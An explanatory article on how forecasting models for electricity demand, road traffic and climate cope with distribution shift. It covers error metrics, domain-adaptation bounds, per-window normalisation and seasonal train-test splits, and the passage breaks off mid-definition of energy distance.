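# How narrow forecasting models cope with ordinary change outside their training data

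## What narrow forecasting models are and how their data can change

A narrow forecasting model is a statistical or machine-learning model trained on one kind of data to predict one kind of quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the traffic past a road sensor or the flow of a river. It has no information about the world beyond its inputs. For example, a model of electricity demand may forecast tomorrow's hourly demand from past demand, forecast temperatures and the date. Unless someone adds a strike or a factory closure as an input, it affects the forecast only after it has changed the demand figures. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid operators use day-ahead demand forecasts to choose which generators run in each hour, because generation has to match demand at all times.

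A developer trains such a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until its forecasts come close to recorded outcomes. This doesn't test the model under conditions absent from the record. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Data are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't.

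Most shifts are undramatic. Weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, and winter gives way to summer. A city puts a sensor on a road that never had one. Electricity demand rises gradually as people buy air conditioners, or a river rises somewhat above its highest recorded level. In a deliberate attack, an adversary searches for the change in the input, often a tiny one, that produces the largest error, which makes the worst case likely. Nobody chooses ordinary changes to mislead the model, so records of past weekends, winters and floods are some guide to them.

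Forecasters often sort their data by the conditions that produced them. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), a study of traffic forecasts, calls each such condition a regime. A regime might be weekdays or weekends, peak or off-peak hours, or a particular group of sensors. A model can do well on average but badly in one regime, particularly a rare one that contributes little to the average.

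### One system or many series

The model that Triebe and colleagues built with MISO, a grid operator serving about 42 million people in 15 US states, is a typical single-system model. It adds up five parts: a slow trend, repeating daily, weekly and yearly cycles, a small neural network applied to the last 15 days of demand, a second network applied to forecast temperatures, and an offset for US holidays. It was trained on hourly demand from 2018 to 2020 in 37 utility territories. Triebe and colleagues shared the two networks across all 37 territories and fitted the trend and cycles to each one separately, whereas many operators fit a separate model to each territory. Sharing reduces the effect of noise in any one series, but it requires assuming that the series behave alike.

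A time-series foundation model takes the sharing much further. Its developers pretrain it on a large, mixed collection of numerical series, and it then forecasts a new series from that series' recent history without further training, which is called "zero-shot" forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, compares this to a language model continuing a prompt after pretraining on many texts. The time-series models are far smaller than the best-known language models. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million. It can take in up to 8,192 past values of a series and forecast up to 1,024 steps ahead (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026).

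This kind of breadth does not give a model general knowledge. Chronos-2 accepts accompanying series, including yes/no flags and categories, but they all enter the network as numbers. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a shop that closes for an extended period. From the sales figures alone, the model forecasts a very wide range of possible sales, because a run of zeros has many possible continuations. With an additional series that marks each day as open or closed, the range stays narrow during the closure and the forecast rises again at the reopening. The model has no concept of a shop in either case, and the information about the closure comes from whoever supplied the additional series.

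Researchers disagree about whether foundation models have overtaken specialised ones. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a foundation model of the same name, reports that the best ones outperform tuned task-specific models on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) concludes from recent benchmarks that they are competitive with finely tuned specialists but no better. The choice of task probably accounts for much of this disagreement. Across 100 varied tasks, Ansari and colleagues found that the foundation model Chronos-2 outperformed every task-specific method on average. On river flow in 1,582 German catchments, however, its median score was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.90 for a group of networks trained on those catchments, and it caught up only after some training on the same data. Bishi and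 colleagues found that traffic models trained on the road network being forecast had lower errors than Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM on all three of their datasets. Foundation models' scores may also be somewhat inflated, because public test data can turn up in their pretraining collections. A specialised model is still hard to beat where a system has years of its own records and someone willing to build a model for it.

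### Input shift and relation shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The data then have a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y given x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y given x) stays the same. For example, hot days may become more common while a day at a given temperature still leads to the same demand. In a relation shift, P(y given x) changes, so the same inputs lead to a different result. This is usually called concept drift, though some writers use that term for both kinds of shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) defines each kind as a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.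 In real data, both often change together.

Seasonal change is mostly input shift, at least in physics. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Epoch Like the Present* that mass, momentum and energy obey the same laws in January and July, so a change of season affects which atmospheric states occur but not how each one evolves.

But whether a change is a relation shift or an input shift depends on which inputs the model has, and much of what appears to be relation shift is input shift in something nobody recorded. If the model for the closed shop has only past sales as its input, it faces a relation shift, because the same sales history that used to precede a busy week now precedes an empty one. If it also has a series showing whether the shop is open, the relation is stable, because closed days have always meant zero sales and only the number of closed days has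 changed.

Practitioners try to separate the effect of weather on electricity consumption from other changes. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, publishes weather-adjusted consumption, an estimate of what the country would have used at the reference temperatures for the period. Raw consumption may fall during a mild winter week only because of the weather, but a fall that remains after the adjustment suggests a change in the economy, the population or people's habits.

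Forecasting methods also handle the two kinds of change unequally. A common remedy is to rescale each stretch of history to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, make the forecast, and then undo the rescaling. Zhao and colleagues do this as a preliminary step. Rescaling removes most changes of level and spread from the model's inputs, but it doesn't remove a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

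### A winter line used in summer

Electricity demand and temperature make a good worked example because the relation between them is simple but not a single straight line. Enedis, which runs most of France's local distribution network, finds that power demand rises almost linearly as the daily mean temperature falls below about 15 °C. emlyon, the Lyon business school, reports the national grid operator's estimate that demand in winter rises by about 2.4 gigawatts (GW) for each degree the temperature drops.

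Suppose, then, a country that uses 50 GW at 15 °C and 2.4 GW more for every degree below that. A forecaster has records for winter days between 0 and 10 °C and fits a straight line to them:

demand in GW = 86 − 2.4 × temperature in °C

At 5 °C the line correctly gives 74 GW. It is right on every winter day in the record, and it would pass any test on other winter days in the same temperature range.

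*e4clim 1.0* (2018), a model of the Italian energy system, is based on the observation that people use electric heating only at low temperatures and air conditioning only at high ones. A plot of demand against temperature therefore forms a U, as *Using Temperature Sensitivity to Estimate Shiftable Electricity Demand* (2021) found for regions of the United States. Now suppose summer comes to the imagined country, where demand stays at 50 GW between 15 and 20 °C and rises by 1 GW for each degree above 20.

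| Daily mean temperature | Forecast from the winter line | Actual demand | Error (forecast minus actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 38 GW | 50 GW | −12 GW |
| 25 °C | 26 GW | 55 GW | −29 GW |
| 30 °C | 14 GW | 60 GW | −46 GW |

At 36 °C the line gives a negative demand. It always returns 14 GW for 30 °C, but this consistency does not help.

This is pure input shift. The relation between temperature and demand never changed, so a 30 °C day in January would also have drawn 60 GW. The line accurately described one arm of the U, and the forecaster had no data on the other. A decision tree, which forecasts the average of similar past cases, would have forecast about 62 GW, the demand on the warmest winter days, for all three summer days. It would have missed by 12, 7 and 2 GW. These errors are much smaller than the line's only by luck, since the tree has no more information about air conditioning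 than the line has.

Relation shift would occur if the winter weather stayed the same but households insulated their homes, so that each degree below 15 °C added 2.0 GW instead of 2.4. At 5 °C the country would then use 70 GW, but the line would still predict 74. This error is far smaller than the summer ones, but the bigger difference is that no amount of data from before the insulation would fix it, whereas a year of ordinary records would have prevented the summer errors.

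A change of season does not by itself put a model outside its training data. Triebe and colleagues trained on three full years and tested on the first nine months of 2021, so every season in the test had appeared three times in the training data. A season may be missing because researchers withheld it on purpose, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did when they trained climate models' machine-learning components on one season and tested them on the rest. It may also be missing because the record is shorter than a year, as when a sensor installed in October has not yet recorded a July. Or this year's season may be unlike the earlier ones. If a summer is hotter than any in the record, a model that takes in both date and temperature receives dates like those in its training data but temperatures outside the range it was trained on.

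### Measuring error, and comparing it with something

The error of a single forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. In the table above it is (12 + 29 + 46) / 3 = 29 GW. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which is about 32 GW for the same three days. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Four errors of 3 GW have an MAE and an RMSE of 3 GW. Three perfect forecasts and one miss of 12 GW have the same MAE but an RMSE of 6 GW. The RMSE is therefore more useful to a grid operator who can absorb small misses but not large ones.

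Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept. In the summer example it is −29 GW, as large as the MAE, so every forecast missed in the same direction. When errors fall in both directions, they offset each other in the bias but not in the MAE. For example, errors of +5 and −5 GW have a bias of zero and an MAE of 5 GW. A forecaster who notices a large bias can subtract it from later forecasts.

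None of these figures is good or bad by itself. An error of 3 GW may be excellent for a volatile week and poor for a quiet one. Forecasters therefore compare it with a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could make, such as the historical average for that hour and weekday. Skill is the fraction of the baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Suppose the baseline for the three summer days is last summer's average, 54 GW. Its errors are +4, −1 and −6 GW, so its MAE is about 3.7 GW and the winter line's skill is about −6.9.

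The MISO results give a realistic example. The baseline forecast repeats the demand from 48 hours earlier, because that is the last day with complete figures when the forecast goes out at 2 pm. Averaged over the 37 territories, the baseline's MAE was 189.8. The model by Triebe and colleagues had an MAE of 78.2, a skill of 0.59, and XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, had an MAE of 108.6, a skill of 0.43. A skill figure depends on how the errors are averaged, and averaging raw errors gives the largest utilities the most weight. When Triebe and colleagues divided each territory's error by the baseline's error before averaging, the two models had average errors of 0.58 and 0.59 times the baseline's, or skills of 0.42 and 0.41.

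Skill matters most when the error rises in a new period or place, because the model may have stopped working or the new conditions may be harder for any method. Bishi and colleagues compared road sensors in one part of Los Angeles with the rest of the network. TimesFM had an MAE of 3.91 miles per hour over the whole network and 4.56 at the separate group of 37 sensors, but the historical average's MAE also rose, from 4.19 to 4.99. TimesFM's skill against the historical average rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.09, so its error was higher because those roads were harder to predict. On weekends in San Diego, by contrast, the historical average improved while both foundation models got worse.

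Another way to separate the causes is to compare the model with one trained for the new conditions. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divide the error of a model trained in season i and tested in season j by the error of the same kind of model trained and tested in season j. Suppose a winter-trained model has an error of 1.5 in winter and 3.0 in summer, while a summer-trained model has an error of 2.5 in summer. The winter model's raw error doubles, but the ratio is 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the shift accounts for a 20% increase and the rest comes from summer being harder to forecast. Calculating the ratio requires enough data from the new season to train a second model, which someone facing the first summer does not have. A baseline is easier to get, but it can also fail. If demand collapses, last year's average becomes inaccurate along with the model, so the skill may hardly change even though the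 operator has no usable forecast.

### A limit on the error in a new setting

Theory gives a partial answer to how bad things can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes/no predictions, where the error is the share of cases a rule gets wrong. Let S be the old setting, T the new one, and h a rule from some fixed set of candidate rules. Then

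ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus half a distance between the settings, plus a term λ. (The version for real samples adds an allowance for estimating the distance, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The distance d depends only on inputs, so estimating it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The term λ is the smallest total that any single candidate rule achieves when its error in the old setting is added to its error in the new one. Because that total includes error in the new setting, λ is unknown until outcomes from that setting arrive.

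The proof compares h with the rule that achieves λ, called the joint rule here. In the new setting, h's error rate is at most the joint rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. The joint rule's error rates in the two settings add up to λ, so h's error rate in the new setting is at most its error rate in the old setting plus ½ d plus λ.

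In the demand example, the forecast can be reduced to whether demand will exceed 72 GW, and each candidate rule predicts that it will when the temperature is below some threshold. The correct threshold is about 5.8 °C before the insulation and 4 °C afterwards. The old rule's error before the insulation is zero, and if the winter weather stays the same, so is the distance between the inputs. Every candidate rule gets the days between the two thresholds wrong in one winter or the other. If one day in ten falls there, λ is 0.1, and the old rule's error after the insulation is also exactly 0.1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that a model may not transfer to new data even when the distance between the inputs is zero.

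In summer, the distance d dominates the bound. The rules "yes below 15 °C" and "yes at any temperature" agree on every winter day in the record and disagree on every day above 20 °C, so d equals 2, its maximum, and the bound allows the old rule to be wrong every time. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the actual error can be small even when d is large. Here the old rule is never wrong, because it answers no on all three summer days in the table and demand never reaches 72 GW.

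The result also does not apply directly to forecasts in gigawatts. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that it extends to numerical losses with an upper limit, and Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses change its form. The more serious difficulty is λ. Its counterpart in a simpler theorem by Ben-David and colleagues is the average difference between the old and new relations, which they expected to be small in practice. This is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one user's mail to another's, because people mostly agree on what spam is. For electricity demand, it is an assumption about how households will heat their homes next winter, which cannot be tested until next winter's demand is known.

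## Traffic forecasts at weekends, off-peak hours and new locations

The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound depends on the whole set of candidate rules, so it is hard to calculate for a large neural network. People who monitor forecasting models often use a simpler distance, between the new readings and the old ones, and treat a large value as a warning. Bishi and colleagues tested this approach on road traffic and found that such distances did not show which changes raise a model's error.

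The researchers used three public sets of road-sensor records, with 1,248 sensors and about 49 million readings in total. METR-LA contains speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles, and PEMS-BAY contains speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, both at five-minute intervals. The San Diego data, taken from the *LargeST* benchmark, contain a year of vehicle counts from 716 sensors at 15-minute intervals. LargeST's developers worried that earlier public datasets were too small and too short to represent real road networks. Every forecast covers the next 12 readings, which is one hour in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and three hours in San Diego.

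Bishi and colleagues tested two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, zero-shot, with their weights frozen. They compared these with three graph models (DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and STAEformer), neural networks that are trained on each dataset and use the connections between sensors. The two classical baselines were the historical average and ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own recent values.

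Bishi and colleagues tested three changes on each dataset, for nine settings in all: from weekdays to weekends, from peak hours (7 to 10 am and 4 to 7 pm) to the rest of the day, and from most of the sensors to a separate group elsewhere in the network. A forecast counted as weekend or off-peak only if all 12 of its steps fell in that period. For the change of location, they grouped the sensors into five clusters by their coordinates and set one cluster aside. The graph models had already trained on every sensor, including those set aside, so the location test is informative only for the frozen models.

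### The size of a shift and the harm it does

The main measure of shift size was the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average amount by which readings have to move to turn one distribution into another. For two equally long lists of numbers, one sorts both lists, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and averages the differences. Suppose a sensor counts 20, 140, 60 and 100 vehicles in four periods of a weekday, and 30, 50, 90 and 70 in the same periods of a Saturday. Sorted, the lists are 20, 60, 100, 140 and 30, 50, 70, 90. The differences are 10, 10, 30 and 50, so the distance is 25 vehicles. The general formula is

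W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

where F⁻¹(u) is the value that a fraction u of the old readings fall below, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for the new readings.

For each setting, the table gives this distance and the change in each foundation model's MAE compared with weekdays, peak hours or the remaining sensors in the same test period. Distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they can be compared only within a dataset.

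| Dataset | Change | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
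| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine settings, the error held steady or fell. The off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, and both models did much better in them. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance of the three San Diego changes and were the only weekends on which the models got worse. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the days in the test period, the 95% interval for Chronos-2's increase in error was 13% to 45%. For TimesFM it was −2% to 20%, so its increase could be due to chance.

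Over all 18 combinations of model and setting, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.51, so larger shifts went with better results, if anything. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because averaging the two models leaves only nine points, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The correlation is also partly due to quiet roads being easy to forecast by any method. When Bishi and colleagues measured harm as lost skill against the historical average, the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

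San Diego weekends were still the worst setting on that measure. Chronos-2's skill fell by 0.56, to about −0.21, and TimesFM's fell by 0.40, to about −0.10. The historical average had a weekend error of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 26.14 for Chronos-2 and 23.82 for TimesFM. Chronos-2 ranked second of six methods on weekdays but fifth at weekends.

The choice of error measure can reverse a result. In San Diego, off-peak forecasts were off by far fewer vehicles, but Chronos-2's error relative to the traffic level rose by 63% because few vehicles use the roads then. In *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026), the percentage error was lower while a blockage was active (6.45%) than over the full test set (9.67%), although the error in seconds was no smaller. Trips took longer during blockages, so an error of the same size was a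 smaller percentage of the travel time.

### Why changes of level and scale drop out

Bishi and colleagues explain the mismatch by the way these models prepare their input. Chronos-2 applies the rescaling described in the previous section to each window of recent readings and reverses it after the forecast, which is called per-window normalisation. Write x for the window, m(x) for its mean, s(x) for its standard deviation, and g for whatever the network does in between. The forecast is

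f(x) = s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a m(x) + b. The standard deviation becomes a s(x), because adding a constant doesn't spread the readings out. The rescaled window is then

(ax + b − a m(x) − b) / (a s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

which is what it was before. The network receives the same numbers and returns the same output, z. Reversing the rescaling gives a s(x) z + a m(x) + b, and since s(x) z + m(x) is the original forecast,

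f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If the outcome also changes from y to ay + b, the error changes from f(x) − y to a(f(x) − y). With a = 1, the error stays the same however large b is, even though the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the size of b and can therefore grow without limit.

A window of 40, 80, 40 and 80 vehicles has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, so the network receives −1, 1, −1 and 1. If it returns −0.9, the forecast is 60 − 18 = 42 vehicles. If 45 vehicles arrive, the error is −3.

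- Add 100 vehicles to everything. The mean is 160, the standard deviation is still 20, and the network receives −1, 1, −1, 1 again. The forecast is 142, the outcome 145 and the error −3, although the distance between the old and new readings is 100.
- Double everything instead. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation 40, so the forecast is 84, the outcome 90 and the error −6. The error has doubled, but so has the traffic, and a baseline that scales with the traffic would have twice its old error too.

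To reduce the influence of outliers, Ansari and colleagues also made Chronos-2 apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values much as a logarithm does. This function acts on numbers that are already rescaled, so it counts as part of g and the result still holds. Bishi and colleagues also checked the released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts, and adding 1,000 changed its error by 0.78%, which they attributed to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM, which uses running means and standard deviations, departed from the rule by less than two parts in ten million.

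The proof covers only changes that affect the window and the outcome alike. If traffic halves just after the window ends, the model reverses its rescaling with the old mean and forecasts too much. The proof also doesn't explain how a small distance can go with a large error. This can happen because the Wasserstein-1 distance ignores the order of the readings. In the earlier example, the weekday counts were 20, 140, 60 and 100. A day with counts of 20, 60, 140 and 100 is at distance zero from that weekday, but a forecaster who expects the weekday pattern misses by 80 vehicles in both the second and third periods. When Bishi and colleagues recomputed the distances on windows rescaled to remove level and scale, the correlation with harm was still negative, at −0.56. This suggests that the timing of traffic within the day matters more than the spread of the readings.

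Distances may still be useful in other comparisons. Bishi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Chen and colleagues found a correlation above 0.60 between the same distance and foundation models' errors across separate datasets. The next section covers work on climate models in which larger shifts also did more harm.

### What went wrong on San Diego Saturdays

Nearly all of the weekend failure came from Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. The weekend failure also grew with lead time. When Chronos-2 forecast three hours ahead, its error across the whole weekend was 51% above its weekday level.

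The length of the input window is a likely explanation, though Bishi and colleagues don't test it. Both models received the last 512 readings from each sensor, which in San Diego cover 128 hours. At 8 am on a Saturday, that window goes back to midnight at the start of Monday, so it includes five weekdays and the quiet early hours of Saturday, but not the previous Saturday. By Sunday, the models have Saturday's readings to work from. The Los Angeles and Bay Area windows were even shorter, at about 43 hours, yet forecasts there were no worse at weekends. But those forecasts run only an hour ahead, so the latest reading is probably a better guide.

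When Bishi and colleagues shortened the window from 128 hours to 48, weekend errors changed by about 3%, and at 24 hours they rose sharply. They could also have used a longer window, since Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 readings, or about 85 days at this interval. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) gave the same model a full week of history on ten transport datasets and let it share information between sensors. Its MAE for Bay Area forecasts one hour ahead was 1.95 miles per hour, against 2.07 for DCRNN. In the audit, DCRNN did better on the same roads, with 1.61 against 1.84 for Chronos-2, averaged over the hour. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the longer window alone for Chronos-2's better result, and Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues didn't use the San Diego data or report weekends separately. But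 a week of history, or an extra input marking the day of the week, is the obvious thing to try before concluding that Chronos-2 can't forecast weekend traffic.

For the graph models the cause is much clearer, because Bishi and colleagues controlled the training data. They trained Graph WaveNet on equal-sized subsets and tested each version on San Diego weekends. The error was 15.35 after training on a random mix of days, 15.60 after training on weekends alone, and 29.27 after training on weekdays alone. Since the subsets were the same size, the missing weekends made the difference. (The 15.35 is oddly lower than the 16.21 that Graph WaveNet reached after training on the full standard data, so small gaps between these runs don't mean much.) Training on all the weekdays still gave an error of 24.67. As with the winter result in the previous section, the remedy is to add ordinary records of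 the missing conditions to the training data.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the frozen models, because their pretraining data almost certainly include many weekends. Chronos-2's data, for example, include hourly taxi trips, pedestrian counts and electricity use. But the frozen models had no sign that the day being forecast was a Saturday, and no data from a recent Saturday on the same road. Even so, they were often the better choice when there were no examples from the new regime. They had lower errors in four of the five settings where Bishi and colleagues could compare them with graph models retrained without the new regime.

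### Attempts at repair

Test-time adaptation means updating a model's parameters while it is in use, from the inputs alone. Bishi and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights, called an adapter, to Chronos-2 and updated them once on each new window. They had set the starting weights using weekday data. On other weekdays, the adapter lowered the model's pinball loss, a score for forecasts that give a range of possible values, by 13.1%. On weekends it raised the loss by 8.3%, and the mean absolute error rose from 26.14 to 27.80. They had preregistered a prediction that adaptation would remove at least a tenth of the weekend deterioration, and they report it as falsified. The adapter had learned to correct weekday forecasts and applied the same kind of correction to weekends.

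They also gave the weekday-trained Graph WaveNet the per-window normalisation that the foundation models use. This raised its weekend error from 24.67 to 27.85. The gap between its weekday and weekend errors still narrowed, from 43% to 26%, because its weekday error rose more.

Choosing the model by timestamp worked, since the calendar shows in advance which days are weekends. For each regime, Bishi and colleagues chose whichever of the historical average, Chronos-2 and TimesFM had the lowest error on a validation period separate from the test. This meant using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends. The weekend error was 21.57. Over the whole test period, the error was 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone and 22.20 for TimesFM.

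The weekend figure is the historical average's own error, so the rule adds no new ability to forecast weekends. It only avoids using a model where that model is known to be poor. The rule also needs past outcomes from every regime, and anyone with a year of those could train a graph model instead. Graph WaveNet, trained on all days, had an error of 18.50 over the whole period. The rule makes most sense for an operator who can't train or maintain such a model. Treating Saturdays and Sundays separately might improve it, since the two days turned out so differently.

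### New locations

The location results are the least reliable part of the audit. In Los Angeles, error was about 20% higher at the separate group of sensors, mostly because traffic on those roads is harder to forecast, as the previous section explained. Chronos-2 had a higher error than the historical average both at those sensors and across the network. In San Diego, error fell by 26% when the sensors were grouped into five clusters but rose with other numbers of clusters, which reduces the count of harmless settings from seven to six.

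These tests also used sensors whose past readings the model receives as input. Roads without a sensor are a harder case. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) estimated current speeds on stretches of freeway that had no detector, using detectors elsewhere. On interstates, where a fifth of the stretches have a detector, the best models' error was 27% lower than the historical average's (3.98 miles per hour, down from 5.43). On tollways, which had only one detector in total, no model improved on the historical average by more than 7%. Most of the remaining error came from unusual congestion between detectors. When a queue forms several miles from the nearest detector, the inputs don't show it until it reaches one, so no model can account for it before then.

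### Possible leakage

The foundation models may have been trained on data from some of these roads. Bishi and colleagues write that neither model's pretraining data are public, but Ansari and colleagues list the data for Chronos-2, which include hourly and daily LargeST traffic for 2017. The audit used 15-minute readings, so Chronos-2 may have been trained on data from the same sensors but not on the exact test values. Google Research names a public collection, GiftEvalPretrain, among the training data for TimesFM 2.5. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of rare-event forecasts, found that this collection contained all 145,063 web-page series used in one of the study's own tests, over the same dates.

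Test data that a model has not seen in training are scarce in general. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, checked 401 datasets against 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. They add that leakage can also be indirect, because a model trained on one series may learn the effects of a pandemic or a financial crisis and reproduce them in another series from the same months.

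Leakage is unlikely to have caused the San Diego failure, because it would tend to lower errors on weekdays and weekends alike, and the weekend errors were still high. It matters more when comparing foundation models with the historical average or with graph models. The evidence is also limited to traffic and to two foundation models, both of which rescale each window, so it can't show that distances fail to predict harm for electricity demand or for models built differently.

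### Errors within an ordinary weekday

An average over weekends or off-peak hours can hide traffic conditions that last only minutes. *New Perspectives on the Use of Online Learning for Congestion Level Prediction* noted in 2020 that good traffic scores often reflect long stretches of free-flowing traffic, when repeating the last reading is nearly enough. Changes from one traffic state to another are harder to predict.

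Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three older foundation models on the Los Angeles and Bay Area data. They classed a forecast period as a transition unless speeds stayed above 55 miles per hour (free-flowing) or below 25 (congested). For Bay Area forecasts one hour ahead, the average error was about 3 miles per hour overall and about 11 in transitions. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true speed 90% of the time. In transitions, Chronos-Bolt's ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

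This happens because traffic on a road close to its capacity either keeps moving at around 65 miles per hour or slows to around 15, and rarely settles in between. If both are equally likely, any single forecast from 15 to 65 has an expected absolute error of 25 miles per hour, and improving on that requires more information. A model can still forecast a good range, but the range has to include both speeds. The foundation models instead produced ranges centred on 30 to 45 miles per hour. Widening them according to recent misses raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage by only about one percentage point. Replacing some of its sampled forecasts with speeds that had followed similar readings at the same sensor raised coverage from 55% to 71%, but also made the ranges wider.

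These figures exaggerate how common the problem is, because Wang and colleagues chose 30 sensors at a time from the 50 most prone to congestion. They also sorted the periods by what happened afterwards. An operator can't know in advance whether the next hour will be a transition, so choosing a model by regime is much harder than choosing one by day of the week.

Accidents and blockages are rarer still. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) compared a learned traffic model with persistence, the assumption that current conditions will continue. During incidents, the learned model's error for queue length was 8.9 times that of persistence one step ahead and 5.9 times six steps ahead. The ratio shrank because persistence became less accurate.

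A lower average error may also not help the person using the forecast. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) points out that a 4% improvement in mean absolute error (MAE) may not occur at the two intersections in its study where there was a useful choice of signal settings. It recommends grouping errors by conditions that are visible when the decision is due, such as the current queue. Grouping them by how busy the road later became shows where the large errors were, but an operator can't act on that because it isn't known when the decision is made.

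## Weather and climate models in another season or a warmer climate

In climate modelling, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that error tended to grow as the test season differed more from the training season. By contrast, Bishi and colleagues found that the size of a shift did not predict which changes would harm a traffic model.

Climate modellers care about seasons missing from a model's training data because a warmer climate poses a similar problem, since there are no observations from the 2050s to train on. A physics-based model computes weather or climate from equations of motion, energy and moisture, so its developers can raise the carbon dioxide level and calculate the consequences. A machine-learning model relies only on relations learned from its training data. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather on a regular grid from observations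 and a physics-based model.

### Training on one season and testing on the others

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into columns that are too wide to show individual clouds. One physics-based model, E3SM-MMF, therefore runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column. This is slow, so researchers train neural networks to replace the cloud simulations. ClimSim is a public dataset for training them, taken from ten simulated years at 384 points around the globe. For each column, a network receives 1,399 numbers, such as the temperature, humidity and wind at 60 heights. It returns 308 numbers, such as the changes that clouds cause in temperature and moisture, and the rain and radiation that reach the ground.

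Stanley-Clamp and colleagues split these data into four regions (the tropics and mid-latitudes of each hemisphere) and four seasons, and trained each network on one season in one region. They used seven network designs, five of which were the top entries in a public ClimSim competition, and trained each design from three random starting points, for a total of 4 × 4 × 7 × 3 = 336 networks. They tested each network on the three seasons it had not trained on, which gave 1,008 results. The upper atmosphere in ClimSim drifts from year to year because the simulation hadn't fully settled when recording began, so they blanked out the top 15 levels to make the season the only large difference between training and test data.

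The error ratio introduced earlier measures harm by dividing a network's error in a season by the error of the same kind of network trained on that season.

Suppose a network trained on winter has the errors in the second column below.

| Test season | Winter-trained network | Network trained on the test season | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Summer | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
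| Autumn | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Training on winter doubles a network's error in autumn but adds only 20% in summer. The winter network's raw error is still highest in summer, because summer is hard for any network to forecast. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the error ratios so that a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 0.5 would cancel out. The plain average of those two ratios is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest that training on winter increased the error overall.

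### Energy distance

For the size of each shift, they used the energy distance. Let X be a random atmospheric state from one season and Y a random state from the other, and let X′ and Y′ be second, independent draws from the same two seasons. Then

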